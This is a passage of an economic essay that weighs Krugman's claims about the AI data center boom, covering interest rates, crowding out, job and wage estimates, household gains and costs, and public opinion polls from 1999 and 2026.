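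The most careful attempt to separate these causes goes against Krugman, though its data end before the jump he is trying to explain. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, studied the natural rate of interest, roughly the inflation-adjusted short-term rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed. Many estimates of it have risen by about 1 percentage point since 2020. They measured how four estimates based on bond prices moved in a three-day window around each major AI model release through 2025. The estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points across these windows, whereas they should have risen if AI news had been raising the natural rate. News about the federal budget accounted for about a fifth of the overall rise, and they call the rest a puzzle.

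Besides the missing year, this result has two limitations. First, investors learn what AI can do from new models, but they learn how much companies plan to borrow mainly from earnings reports and bond sales. Second, the method tries to remove the extra return that investors demand for holding long-term bonds, and a large increase in corporate debt might raise that return. Christensen and Rudebusch therefore have good evidence against the idea that excitement about AI's future raised rates, but weaker evidence against Krugman's version, in which companies need a lot of money now. Repeating the exercise for 2026, using the dates on which hyperscalers raised their spending plans, would be a much better test of his claim.

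Fed officials also disagree about AI's effect on interest rates. Governor Michael Barr modestly raised his estimate of the natural rate because of higher productivity, and he expects AI to increase demand for capital. Warsh expects AI to hold prices down by making production cheaper, which would allow lower rates. Barr's reasoning is close to Krugman's, as is that of a Reuters columnist who thinks AI spending is "perhaps" a bigger driver of bond yields than the oil shock.

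In August, Goldman's economists Jessica Rindels and David Mericle estimated that AI borrowing had raised corporate borrowing costs by only 0.05 percentage points. Krugman is trying to explain a rise of about 1.3 points in mortgage rates. The two figures measure different things, and Goldman published before the worst of the selloff, but the effect would have to be many times larger than Goldman's estimate for AI to be the main cause. AI probably contributed something, but Krugman's stronger claim, that it contributed more than the war did, is still a guess.

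### Crowding out now and in the 1990s

Krugman's most direct evidence of crowding out is a pair of charts from October 6. In one, borrowed from the financier Steve Rattner, data center construction climbs while companies build less housing, office space and factories. The other shows business investment in technology rising as a percentage of GDP since the beginning of 2023, while all other business investment falls. Krugman thinks this clearly reveals "dramatic crowding out".

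The charts fit his explanation, but they would look similar if other investment had fallen for reasons unrelated to AI. Factory construction was likely to drop once companies had finished the plants they began under Biden. Developers had little reason to build offices after so many people began working from home. Mortgage rates had already risen steeply in 2022, before the AI boom. And because both lines are percentages of GDP, other investment could grow in dollars and still fall on the chart if it grew more slowly than the economy.

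The charts begin in 2023, but the surge in interest rates that Krugman blames on AI came in 2026. Any investment lost before then must have been lost for some other reason, or because data centers were competing for workers and materials rather than for credit.

Goldman found that this kind of competition does occur. Rindels and Mericle report that contractors' gross margins on data centers are more than twice those on non-technology projects, so contractors move workers and equipment to data centers. Companies also cut other technology spending to pay for AI. But higher borrowing costs reduced investment outside AI by only perhaps $10 billion in a year when AI investment was about $600 billion. Rindels and Mericle conclude that people exaggerate both how much AI adds to economic growth and how much it displaces.

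The American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, quotes a January 2026 warning from Jason Thomas of the investment firm Carlyle that data centers might absorb virtually all the private money available for new investment outside housing. Goldman's findings in August fell far short of that.

Krugman made the same chart for the 1990s to see whether every technology boom crowds out other investment. In that boom, other investment rose along with technology investment. He thinks this was mostly because foreigners were putting large sums into the United States. A country can only pay for investment out of its own saving or with money from abroad, so when more comes from abroad, companies can buy computers without taking funds from homebuilders. He sees no such surge in foreign money in the balance-of-payments data this time, despite Trump's claims to have attracted it.

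Krugman's comparison with the 1990s technology boom makes his case more credible because it shows that crowding out depends on circumstances. But foreign capital wasn't the only difference between the two booms. The federal government went from large deficits to a budget surplus by 1998, so it stopped competing for savings just as technology companies needed them. It now borrows heavily, so one could also conclude from the comparison that government deficits explain why other investment is suffering today. The ten-year Treasury yield was also above 5 percent for most of the late 1990s, about where it was in December 2026, so rates at that level don't have to stop other businesses from investing.

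Krugman says that most AI hardware comes from abroad, and when a country imports more than it exports, foreigners have to finance the difference. If chip imports have surged and foreign financing hasn't, Americans must be importing less of other things or exporting more, perhaps partly because of tariffs. Trade data broken down by product would show whether the chips replaced other imports, and if so, whether those were machinery that other industries needed or consumer goods.

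Crowding out leaves the country poorer only if the AI campuses are worth less in the long run than the factories they displaced. Krugman refuses to assume that they are worth more. He says that Trump's 2025 tax law effectively subsidizes data centers and that private companies can waste money just as governments can, citing the $80 billion that Meta spent on its virtual-reality "metaverse". One expensive failure is weak evidence about AI, but his point about taxes is a good one, because a company that gets a tax break has reason to build data centers that it wouldn't build at full cost.

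### Two readings of flat construction

On September 30, Krugman cited flat nonresidential construction as evidence that even physically building a data center takes "relatively little construction", in a passage Smith quotes in his reply. Six days later, Krugman used construction data to argue that data centers were displacing housing, offices and factories. The two arguments seem hard to reconcile, since a project that needs little construction shouldn't displace much of it elsewhere.

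Total construction can stay flat while data center construction booms if other building falls by the same amount. So if Krugman is right that data centers displace other building, we can't infer from the flat total how much building data centers need.

Krugman can keep his September 30 conclusion without using the chart as evidence, because Van Nieuwerburgh's breakdown of what a campus costs already supports it.

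Both claims can be true if AI displaces construction mainly through interest rates. A hyperscaler that borrows to buy chips, not buildings, might still raise rates enough to make an apartment block too expensive for someone else to finance. Other construction could then fall by more than data center construction rises, reducing the total. Total construction was roughly flat in dollars and fell somewhat after inflation, which is consistent with a modest effect of this kind but hardly with a dramatic one.

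The October argument would also have supported Krugman's case in September, because electricians who move from displaced projects to data centers don't add to employment. But employment in the trades that data centers use did rise, so the displacement can't have been complete.

### Ten million workers

On October 11, Krugman (2026) argued in *Will AI Crowd Out Jobs?* that data centers hurt workers by using up capital that would otherwise have gone to industries that employ far more people. This was a change from June, when he was skeptical that AI would do labor much harm. In *Technology, Capital and Skills*, written that month, Krugman (2026) recalled that the economist David Ricardo told Parliament in 1819 that machinery wouldn't hurt workers, but had changed his mind by 1821.

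Krugman puts the country's fixed assets, such as buildings and equipment, at around $700,000 per worker. At that ratio, the $8.2 billion spent on Van Nieuwerburgh's campus would support about 11,700 jobs elsewhere. A data center of that size employs around 100 people, so a dollar spent on data centers supports about 1 percent as many jobs as a dollar spent elsewhere.

He then scales this up to the whole buildout and gets "roughly ten million fewer workers". But $10.3 trillion divided by $700,000 is 14.7 million. Subtracting the jobs at the data centers hardly matters, because about 1,250 campuses with 100 workers each would employ only 125,000 people. His opening summary gives the result without the steps, and several adjustments could account for the missing 4 million or so:

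- If he counted only the 183 gigawatts that companies finish by 2032, the cost would be $7.5 trillion and the answer 10.7 million.
- If he allowed for growth in capital per worker, at 5 percent a year it would reach about $985,000 after seven years, and the answer would be 10.5 million.
- He may have allowed for chips that wear out before 2032, or for AI displacing only part of the other investment.

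He may also have rounded down to be safe, since he calls it a back-of-the-envelope estimate. However, the starting figure was already out of date, because Krugman was still using "more than $10 trillion" six days after the version with nearly $9 trillion came out. With the newer total, the unadjusted answer is about 13 million. If companies build half as much, which Greenstein thinks is plausible, it is a little over 6 million.

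The figure of $700,000 per job is a bigger problem. Multiplied by the country's roughly 160 million jobs, it comes to $112 trillion, which is so much that it must include homes, roads and public buildings as well as workplaces. Housing is one of the things Krugman says AI is displacing, but a house employs nobody once it is finished. If a data center displaces $8.2 billion of housing, builders lose a lot of work for a year or two, but the country doesn't lose 11,700 permanent jobs.

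Capital per worker also varies widely by industry, and a power plant has far more of it than a restaurant. Higher interest rates mostly discourage long-lived, expensive projects, so the investment that AI crowds out probably supports fewer jobs per dollar than average. That would make Krugman's estimate too high, even if he were right about how much investment disappears.

When there is less capital, people stay in the workforce but work with older or fewer machines and produce less. Krugman himself says he isn't predicting ten million more unemployed. He expects weaker demand for labor to hold down wages and speed up the fall in workers' share of national income. The ten million figure is best read as the amount of labor demand that would be lost at today's wages, which is much less alarming than it first sounds.

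If AI displaced $10.3 trillion of other investment, the rest of the economy would have about 9 percent less capital than the $112 trillion it has now. Under a common textbook assumption, a 1 percent loss of capital reduces output per worker, and with it wages, by about a third of a percent, so wages would be around 3 percent lower than they would otherwise have been. That is a serious loss for most families, but this rough estimate assumes that every dollar spent on AI would otherwise have gone to other investment. It also ignores AI's own effect on wages, whether by making workers more productive or by replacing them.

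The estimate of job losses depends far more on how much other investment AI is assumed to displace than on the figure for capital per worker. If all $600 billion of AI investment in 2026 had come out of other investment, Krugman's method would give about 860,000 jobs lost for the year. If only the $10 billion that Goldman attributes to higher borrowing costs had been displaced, it would give about 14,000.

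## What households gain from AI and what they pay

Krugman's estimate of lost labor demand leaves out what people get from using AI. Noah Smith sees a similar gap in the September column, writing that Krugman "basically ignored" the boom's benefits, including tax revenue, economic growth, and the value of AI products to their users. Smith admits that ordinary Americans could be getting more, and that nobody knows how AI will affect income distribution in the long run, but he thinks they already benefit substantially.

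He attributes Krugman's view to a blind spot about new technology, citing a 2011 post in which Krugman wrote that American kitchens had changed little since 1957. Countertop microwaves, food processors and induction stoves had all arrived in between. Krugman could be right about chatbots even if he was wrong about kitchens, but gains that people enjoy at home are easy to miss in charts about jobs and investment.

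### Who uses AI

More than half of working-age Americans use generative AI, the kind that produces text or images on request. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, put the share at 56 percent, or about 115 million people, in late 2025, up from 45 percent in August 2024. In their March 2026 survey of 1,908 users, 84 percent used AI to look for information, 55 percent for practical guidance, 54 percent for writing and 40 percent for technical help such as coding. Nearly half used it for work, though the median respondent said it supported only about a tenth of their work.

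Very few Americans pay for AI themselves. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) examined card payments by 174 million American consumers. In April 2026, 2.9 percent of them were paying for at least one product from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI, and nearly all of those paid $30 a month or less. People earning more than $200,000 a year were 1.7 times as likely to pay as people earning less than $50,000, which is a fairly small gap for a technology described as "of, by and for oligarchs".

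In the survey, by contrast, a quarter of users had a paid subscription, which would be about 14 percent of all working-age adults. Some presumably have one through an employer, which the card data exclude. But employer subscriptions probably don't explain a nearly fivefold difference, so the survey likely includes too many keen users. That matters because Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the same people to estimate what AI is worth.

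### What AI is worth to its users

Most people use AI for free, so its price is a poor guide to its value. Economists try instead to measure consumer surplus, the value users get from a product beyond what they pay for it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues offered each respondent one sum, drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500, and asked whether they would give up access to all AI tools for one month in exchange. They used the number of people who refused each amount to plot a demand curve, from which they estimated the median and average value. The median is the sum that half of users would accept, and the average is the area under the curve up to $500.

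The average value per user was $124.50 a month, and the median was about $11.40. Multiplying the average by 12 months and 115 million users gives $172 billion a year. The same method gave $116 billion in July 2025, and Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes an earlier estimate of $97 billion for 2024. Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?* reports $183 billion for July 2026. All of the latest increase came from new users. The value per user had fallen slightly since March, even though companies kept releasing better models.

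The most important thing about these results is the gap between the average and the median, which exists because a minority of users value AI very highly. About 12 percent of people offered $500 turned it down. If each of them valued AI at exactly $500 a month, they alone would contribute $60 to the average of $124.50. Since respondents were split among seven amounts, only about 270 people saw the $500 offer, and about 33 of them refused it. Nearly half of the $172 billion is therefore estimated from the answers of about 33 people. The $500 limit is conservative, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues say, because some people would hold out for more, but this also means that the average depends heavily on where they set the limit.

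The survey has other weaknesses, and the researchers acknowledge several of them. The question was hypothetical, so nobody lost access or received any money, and people may name a different price when they have to go without AI. The respondents came from an online panel, where people are probably more comfortable with technology than the general public. Other errors could instead make the survey understate AI's value. People can put off some tasks for a month, so they might want more than 12 times as much money to give up AI for a year. Respondents may also have forgotten about the AI built into search engines and customer service.

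The median value people place on AI is a better test of Krugman's title than the total. Half of users would give up every AI tool for a month for about the price of a sandwich and a coffee, and 44 percent of working-age adults weren't using AI at all. If we rank all of these adults by how much they value AI, the median adult is a user who, judging by the fitted curve, would give it up for a month for less than a dollar. By this measure, AI does almost nothing directly for the median adult, though it does a great deal for perhaps one user in eight.

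The total is a better test of the claim that hardly any of the benefits reach regular people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare this total with worldwide consumer revenue from these tools, which a consulting firm put at about $14 billion for 2025, and infer that consumers capture most of the gains. Egan and colleagues expect this to continue. They find that users are very sensitive to price and see the main services as increasingly interchangeable, and that only 20 to 45 percent of a provider's customers are still paying a year later. Unless one company becomes much better than the rest, none can charge much. DeLong (2026), in *CROSSPOST*, also expects competition between AI companies to benefit users in ways that national accounts miss, with huge investment but tiny gains in measured GDP.

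But revenue is a poor measure of what the owners have gained so far. They have done well mainly because their shares went up.

### Growth and share prices

Smith argues that the boom keeps people in work. In *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy*, published on Noahpinion in August, he called the boom the one thing keeping the country afloat. He warned that if most states banned new data centers, many Americans would lose their jobs and retirement savings would fall.

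Commentators have often reached this view by subtracting data centers from economic growth. Fortune (2025) reported that Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, had calculated that growth in the first half of 2025 would have been close to zero without data centers. The journalist Matthew Yglesias objects that a dynamic market economy doesn't work that way. If companies had built fewer data centers, interest rates would probably have been lower, and other businesses would have hired some of the workers.

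Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, has since tried to allow for this by using the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to compare 2026 with a hypothetical 2026 in which data center investment had stayed on its earlier trend. By the third quarter, investment was above that trend by 1.3 percent of GDP. About 1 percentage point of that went to imported equipment, which adds nothing to American output. In the model, the Fed also raises interest rates to restrain demand, which discourages homebuilding. The buildout on its own raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent and lowered unemployment by about 0.1 percentage points.

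Adding the rise in AI companies' share prices doubled the effect on GDP to 0.6 percent and brought the effect on unemployment to 0.3 points, or about 500,000 people in a labor force of 170 million. Many of them probably work in shops, restaurants and other businesses that Krugman's charts don't cover, so Smith has a point. But "blow up" is much too strong if Furman is right. In his model, the end of both the buildout and the share gains would take about half a point off growth in the first year and a quarter point in the second, far short of a recession. Furman stresses that this is just one model, and a real crash could do more harm if it frightened lenders or employers.

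Rising share prices add to growth because people who own shares feel richer and spend more. "Trickling down" is a fair description of this benefit, though Smith says he wouldn't describe the benefits of AI that way. According to Furman, seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT came out. Their value more than tripled, while the rest of the market rose by about half.

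Most of the stock market gains from the AI boom went to people who were already well off. According to the Federal Reserve's data on household wealth, the richest tenth of households own well over four-fifths of the shares that households hold, and roughly four in ten households own none, even through a retirement fund. A nurse with a pension account has gained something from the boom, but far less than a founder or an early investor.

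These gains can also disappear. *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (MacCarthy and Klaus, 2026) describes a November market crash that wiped out some $3 trillion, and traces it to doubts about whether AI will ever earn back what companies are spending. In October, the research firm Gartner had estimated that the industry would spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and take in $3.6 trillion in related revenue. The $3 trillion loss was about 17 times the annual consumer surplus estimated by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. The two sums aren't directly comparable, because a share price reflects many years of expected profits, but owners have far more at stake than a comparison with $14 billion of revenue implies. Krugman could accept every figure on consumer surplus and still argue that owners gained the most.

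### Productivity and wages

Higher pay would do more for most families than free software or a rising stock market, but so far there is little sign of higher pay outside construction.

In the summer of 2026, Federal Reserve staff economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues reviewed the evidence in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* and found that AI's effects on productivity and the labor market were small so far. They think the recent pickup in productivity growth mostly reflects factors that came before generative AI. They see some effect on people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations, and they expect most of the change to come later. Most firms were using AI lightly or not at all.

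Surveys of managers show similar results. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) report in *AI, Productivity, and Work* that executives at typical American firms think AI has made their businesses more productive, but that the measured gains are smaller than the perceived ones. The gains seem to come mainly from new products and extra demand, and less from cutting costs. This could be good for employees, because a firm that grows with AI has less reason to lay people off than one that uses it to shrink its payroll.

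Brynjolfsson is more optimistic than the Fed's staff. According to The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*, he argues that fewer workers must have been producing more, because output grew strongly at the end of 2025 even though officials had revised job growth down by about 403,000. But spending on AI infrastructure could have produced the same figures without AI making anyone more productive. The Decoder also notes that he co-founded an AI consulting firm. Noahpinion's *Roundup #78* quotes an opposing view that the gains have yet to show up convincingly in national statistics and that some studies find no effect on hours or wages.

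Official statistics have no separate entry for AI, so *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, a study from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the national accounts, had to estimate AI's effects indirectly. The main model showed that AI raised productivity, but the results became less robust under different assumptions about when AI became widespread. An effect that depends on that timing is probably still too small to have changed the average paycheck much.

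### Taxes and house prices

Smith's fiscal argument is strongest at the county level. A hyperscale data center campus can become one of a county's largest taxpayers, according to Brookings, and it sends no children to the local schools. The county can spend the money on teachers or use it to lower everyone else's property tax, and either way residents benefit even if they never work at the data center or use a chatbot.

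States often give some of the money back. Virginia exempts data centers from sales tax on their equipment, which cost the state an estimated $1.6 billion in fiscal 2025, or about $180 per resident. That is a real loss only if the companies would have built there without the exemption. Brookings finds that incentives come to only about 2 percent of construction investment in counties with hyperscale campuses, and that companies choose these sites for power, land and fiber connections. Incentives that small are unlikely to decide where a campus goes, so Virginia may be paying for campuses it would have gotten anyway. For smaller data centers whose owners rent out space, incentives come to 62 percent of investment and could well be decisive, but those centers create fewer jobs.

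House prices may matter more to residents than either tax. Brookings finds that prices rise 2 to 5 percent in places that get their first large data center. The owner of a $400,000 house would gain $8,000 to $20,000 on paper, while a renter gains nothing and may eventually pay higher rent. Houses next to the noise can also lose value even when the average price in the area rises.

### Electricity bills

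Residential electricity rates rose about 32 percent between July 2020 and July 2025, somewhat faster than consumer prices in general, which rose about 25 percent. Data centers may be one cause, but fuel prices, storm damage and the replacement of old power lines also affect bills.

A new data center can raise or lower electricity rates. It adds to demand, so the grid may need expensive new power stations. But much of a utility's cost is for wires and equipment that it has to maintain anyway, and a large new customer helps pay for them. The net effect depends on how much spare capacity the region has and how regulators divide the cost.

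The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites several studies that found little evidence that data centers had already caused large local increases in power bills. They include a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study of what drives retail electricity prices and a Rutgers University study that concluded "mostly not yet". Cato opposes this sort of regulation on principle and calls most of the public alarm nonsense, but the studies are still useful evidence against blaming data centers for every rise in a power bill.

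"Not yet" may already be out of date in the region served by PJM, which runs the grid for 65 million people in 13 states. Brookings reports that the cost of supplying PJM's power rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in a year, and that data centers caused nearly two-thirds of the rise. Their share is around $8 billion, or about $120 for each person in the region. Households don't pay all of it directly, because shops, factories and the data centers themselves also buy power, but businesses pass some of their costs on to customers.

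Smith worries about the energy data centers use, but not the water. In his August post he says that they recycle most of their water but already consume more than 7 percent of the country's electricity, a share that is growing fast. He fears that in the long run AI could become so valuable that its owners outbid ordinary people for energy, and he thinks some limit on the resources devoted to AI would then be good. This is speculation about a distant future, but it puts him closer to the opponents of data centers than his reply to Krugman suggests.

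For people who live beside a data center, pollution may be a bigger worry than electricity bills. *Who Pays for AI's Buildout?* (LeFlore, 2026) describes the Memphis data centers of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which have run on dozens of gas turbines near a mostly Black neighborhood that leads Tennessee in asthma-related emergency visits. Most of the turbines had no air-quality permits for about a year. The high asthma rate predates the turbines, so it isn't evidence that they caused it, but it does mean that extra pollution would do more harm there than in most places. LeFlore, who works for the advocacy group Better Markets, argues that neighbors, electricity customers and taxpayers bear the costs of the AI boom while shareholders and employees collect the profits.

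### Chips and mortgages

AI also makes some ordinary goods more expensive. Data centers use huge quantities of the memory chips that phones, laptops and game consoles also need. Carollo and colleagues find that memory prices have surged and may rise further while demand exceeds what factories can make. Software prices have also gone up, perhaps partly because companies have added AI features. Together these increases raised the overall inflation rate. People who never use AI pay more when they replace a laptop and get nothing in return.

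Higher mortgage rates could be the largest cost for families who take out a new loan. On a new $300,000 mortgage, the 1.3-point rise in rates that Krugman wants to explain adds about $3,900 in interest in the first year. As the dispute over crowding out showed, AI's share of that increase is mostly a guess. If AI had raised mortgage rates by only the 0.05 points that Goldman Sachs estimated for corporate borrowers, the cost would be $150. Homeowners who already have a fixed-rate mortgage pay nothing extra unless they move, and people with savings in the bank earn more interest.

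### Missing white-collar jobs

AI may also hurt households by leading employers to advertise fewer jobs. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and RAISE US estimated that the country had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend predicted. According to Axios' *1m+ missing jobs* (2026), white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The gap came from a lack of hiring, much more than from layoffs. The report names AI as a possible cause.

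The figure of 1.5 million is the gap between actual white-collar employment and its pre-2020 trend, so it depends on the assumption that these jobs would have kept growing at the old pace. The cause of the gap can't be inferred from its size. The decline began within five months of ChatGPT's release, when few companies could have reorganized their offices around it. Interest rates had just risen steeply, and many technology companies had overhired during the pandemic. Both would have reduced hiring in offices more than in hospitals or on building sites.

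AI may well have contributed later on. A cautious employer can easily freeze hiring to find out how much of the work software can do. A freeze would hurt young people first, which fits the effect on early-career workers that the Fed's staff describe. To separate AI from the other causes, researchers would need to compare jobs that AI can do with similar office jobs that it can't, preferably in the same companies. If hiring fell equally in both, AI probably wasn't responsible. Until someone does this for the missing 1.5 million, it would be a mistake to assume that AI accounts for all of them or for none.

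### Labor's share of income

Krugman expects weaker pay because, he argues, the AI boom weakens demand for workers. In *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, published on October 18, Krugman (2026) builds on this argument to suggest that wages could conceivably even fall after inflation. He also thinks the labor share, the part of national income paid to workers as wages and benefits, would fall faster than it has over the past 25 years.

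He adds that a small class of very rich people owns most of the stock market. If everyone owned an equal share, a shift from wages to profits would make little difference, because people would get back as shareholders what they lost as employees. With ownership so concentrated, a falling labor share in his view increases the political power of the very rich as well as their wealth.

Official figures support Krugman's claim that workers' share of income is falling. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that employee pay and benefits were 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter. That put 2026 on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. Each percentage point is worth around $340 billion a year, or about $2,100 per job.

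These figures don't show that AI caused the fall in labor's share of income. By Krugman's own account, the share was falling long before the AI boom, and his argument for a faster fall depends on AI displacing a lot of other investment, which Goldman's economists doubt. The share is also measured against gross domestic income, which includes the money companies need to replace worn-out equipment. AI chips lose their value within a few years, so as companies buy more of them, a growing part of gross income pays for replacements. Labor's share can then fall without owners keeping any more for themselves. A share of net income, which subtracts that wear, would be a fairer test of whether workers are losing out to oligarchs.

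### An account for a typical household

The amounts in the table below are annual unless marked otherwise. Several are rough calculations from the figures above, and they shouldn't be added together because they apply to different people.

| Item | Likely effect on a household | How well it is known |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI | About $140 for the median user; nothing for a nonuser | Measured, with a hypothetical question |
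| Jobs supported by the boom | An extra job for about one household in 260 | Guessed, from one model |
| Share prices | Little or nothing for most; a lot for the richest tenth | Ownership is measured; whether the gains will last is a guess |
| Electricity | Up to about $120 a person in the PJM region; apparently little elsewhere so far | Regional costs are measured; the part that reaches home bills is a guess |
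| New $300,000 mortgage | $150 to $3,900 in the first year | The rise in rates is measured; AI's part in it is a guess |
| Phones, computers and software | Higher prices | The direction is measured; the cost per household is missing |
| Pay | No clear change so far | Measured poorly |

Most households don't take out a mortgage in any given year and don't own many shares. For them, the direct gains and costs of AI probably each come to tens or hundreds of dollars, and the evidence isn't good enough to say which is larger. "Does nothing for them" is therefore a fair summary of the middle household's finances, but it poorly describes the lives of the minority who wouldn't give up AI for $500 a month. If Krugman is even partly right about interest rates, a family buying its first home in 2026 could easily have lost more than it gained.

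Some of the most important items are missing from the table because nobody has put a price on them. A chatbot might persuade someone to see a doctor in time, or help a child who can't afford a tutor. It might also help a criminal write a convincing scam. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their estimate leaves out such side effects, including addiction and the loss or gain of expertise. Worrying about losing a job to AI also harms people, even those who end up keeping their jobs.

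Future gains are even harder to estimate. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two well-known papers from 2024, one by Daron Acemoglu and the other by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. Both used the same formula to predict how much AI would raise productivity, but they got very different answers because they used different assumptions. A family told to wait for the benefits can't learn from either paper how long that will take.

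### Bernstein's proposals

Jared Bernstein, whose post Krugman recommended, was President Biden's chief economic adviser. Bernstein and Bloom (2026), in *The Data Center Pause We Need*, support a pause in data center construction and propose using it to negotiate a better deal. Ron Bloom, the co-author, helped lead the Obama administration's rescue of the car industry. They see the opposition to data centers as partly a proxy for a fight over AI itself, and they think the industry wants computing power badly enough to make concessions. The deal has three parts:

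- **Project labor agreements.** Unions and developers would settle wages, benefits and work rules before construction starts, and every contractor would have to follow them. Workers would get standard local pay and apprenticeships. Developers would get a steady supply of skilled labor and a promise of no strikes.
- **Community benefits agreements.** The developer would provide cheaper electricity and water for the surrounding area, pay for the roads and substations the project needs, invest in schools and parks, and hire locally. An independent local body would monitor the agreement, with real penalties for breaking it.
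- **More domestic production.** The government would extend the incentives of the CHIPS Act, which subsidizes American chip factories, to the later steps that turn a finished chip into a server. The United States imports well over 95 percent of the servers it installs.

Smith likes only some of these ideas. The community agreements seem the most useful, because they would compensate the people who bear the local costs. A town could enforce a discount on electricity, but not a politician's promise of future prosperity. But towns compete for tax revenue, so a developer could refuse and go to a poorer county that asks for less. A pause in many places at once would make that harder, which is presumably why Bernstein and Bloom want to negotiate during one.

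Domestic production involves the most money. Bernstein and Bloom expect about $3 trillion of spending on chips and servers through 2035, most of which would currently go abroad. Furman's figures on imports suggest that making even part of that equipment in the United States would add to GDP. But American factories would need years to catch up, and their servers would probably cost more. Because the economy is near full employment, they would also have to hire many workers away from other businesses, so the gain would come more from better jobs than from additional ones.

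None of the deal's three parts would do much for a renter in a city with no data center who doesn't work in construction or manufacturing. Bernstein and Bloom recognize this and want the deal to be part of a broader settlement that includes AI safety rules, protection for workers whom AI displaces, and reliable ways to share the economic gains, but they give far less detail about those. In August, Smith suggested redistributing some of the income from AI or reserving enough energy and other natural resources for people, either of which could reach everyone.

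## The comparison with the 1990s technology boom

Krugman finds the hostility to AI astonishing because he remembers how people greeted the technology boom of the 1990s. Memory is unreliable after nearly 30 years, but pollsters measured the public mood during the boom.

### Computers and the internet in 1999

Polls from the time mostly support Krugman. Langdon Winner, a political theorist and longtime critic of technological hype, used the same word as Krugman when he described "giddy excitement" about technology everywhere he looked in *Enthusiasm and Concern* (2000). He thought a new poll showed that ordinary people shared it. National Public Radio, the Kaiser Family Foundation and Harvard's Kennedy School had sponsored the poll of 1,506 adults in November and December 1999. Among people with a computer at home, 64 percent said it had made their lives better, 34 percent said it hadn't made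 much difference and 2 percent said it had made their lives worse. Winner's figures mainly cover adults aged 60 and under, so they may slightly overstate how positive adults were overall.

Gallup asked internet users a similar question in February 2000. According to Moore, in *Americans Say Internet Makes Their Lives Better*, 72 percent said the internet had made their lives better, 26 percent said it had made no difference and 2 percent said it had made their lives worse.

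Both questions went only to people who had chosen to use the technology. Pew Research Center's *1999 Millennium Survey* (1999) is more useful because it also included people who hadn't. In April and May 1999, Pew asked whether various inventions and social changes had been changes for the better, changes for the worse, or hadn't made much difference. Sixty-nine percent called the internet a change for the better and 18 percent a change for the worse.

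The closest modern match is a YouGov poll question from February and March 2026 about whether technologies have had positive or negative effects on society (*Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology’s effect*, 2026).

| Technology | Change for the better (Pew, 1999) | Positive effect on society (YouGov, 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Computers | 87% | 77% |
| Television | 73% | 56% |
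| The internet | 69% | 65% |
| Cell phones (1999), smartphones (2026) | 66% | 61% |
| AI | not asked | 29% |

The internet got nearly the same rating in both polls, even though the wording differed and Pew interviewed people by telephone while YouGov surveyed them online. Those differences therefore can't explain why AI scored 36 points lower. Americans haven't turned against technology in general, either. Krugman is right that AI's unpopularity is unusual, but it isn't unique, since only 26 percent of people in the YouGov poll thought social media had been good for society.

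Americans in 1999 also disliked some new things. Only 15 percent thought the cloning of sheep was a change for the better. For health maintenance organizations (HMOs), insurance plans that hold down costs by limiting patients' choice of doctors, 31 percent saw a change for the better and 49 percent a change for the worse. Those figures are close to AI's 29 percent positive and 43 percent negative. Many people were in an HMO because their employer had picked it to save money, which is a lot like one of the complaints about AI that Krugman listed in June.

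### People who got nothing from the internet

The column's title implies that people would like AI more if it did something for them. The internet's early popularity doesn't fit that well. Gallup found that 47 percent of adults had recently used the internet as of November 1998, and 54 percent as of February 2000. Pew conducted its survey between those dates. Even if every recent user approved of the internet, about a sixth of adults must have approved of it without having used it recently.

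By contrast, more than half of working-age Americans use AI, but fewer than a third think it has been good for society.

The two technologies are also surprisingly close in how many people say they have benefited from them. Assuming that everyone who wasn't using the internet in February 2000 would have told Gallup it made no difference to them, about 39 percent of all adults would have said it had made their lives better and 1 percent worse. YouGov found that 30 percent of Americans thought AI had affected their own lives positively and 26 percent negatively. The 1 percent is probably too low, because some people who were offline may have felt harmed by the internet anyway. Still, the two technologies differ mostly in how many people feel harmed by them. Someone for whom AI did nothing would presumably have told YouGov that it had no effect.

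The benefits people expect may matter more than those they already get, and Krugman has better evidence about expectations. The Star's *Tech leaders are all in on AI. The public, not so much* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, cites a survey by the communications firm Edelman. Two-thirds of low-income Americans and nearly half of those with high incomes agreed that people like them would be left behind by generative AI "rather than realise any real advantages". People who hadn't yet gone online in 1999 could look forward to doing so, whereas many Americans seem to expect that they'll never get much out of AI.

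### Worries of the time

The "giddy optimism" Krugman remembers coexisted with a good deal of unease. People could love computers and still think everything was moving too quickly. In the 1999 poll Winner discussed, 56 percent agreed that science and technology make "our way of life change too fast", not far below the 64 percent who told AP-NORC in September 2026 that AI was developing too fast. The 1999 figure may be inflated, because people tend to agree with statements that an interviewer reads to them, and it covers all of science and technology, not just one technology.

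Other worries sound familiar too. Forty-three percent felt left behind by computers. Of those with a computer at home, 57 percent said they were spending less time with family and friends. Large majorities of people who recognized problems such as online pornography, hate speech and false advertising wanted the government to address them. *Technology Effect* (Harris 2000) reported that a UCLA study found widespread concern about companies tracking and collecting personal data. After hackers shut down several websites in February 2000, a fifth of the users Gallup polled said the news made them less likely to go online at all.

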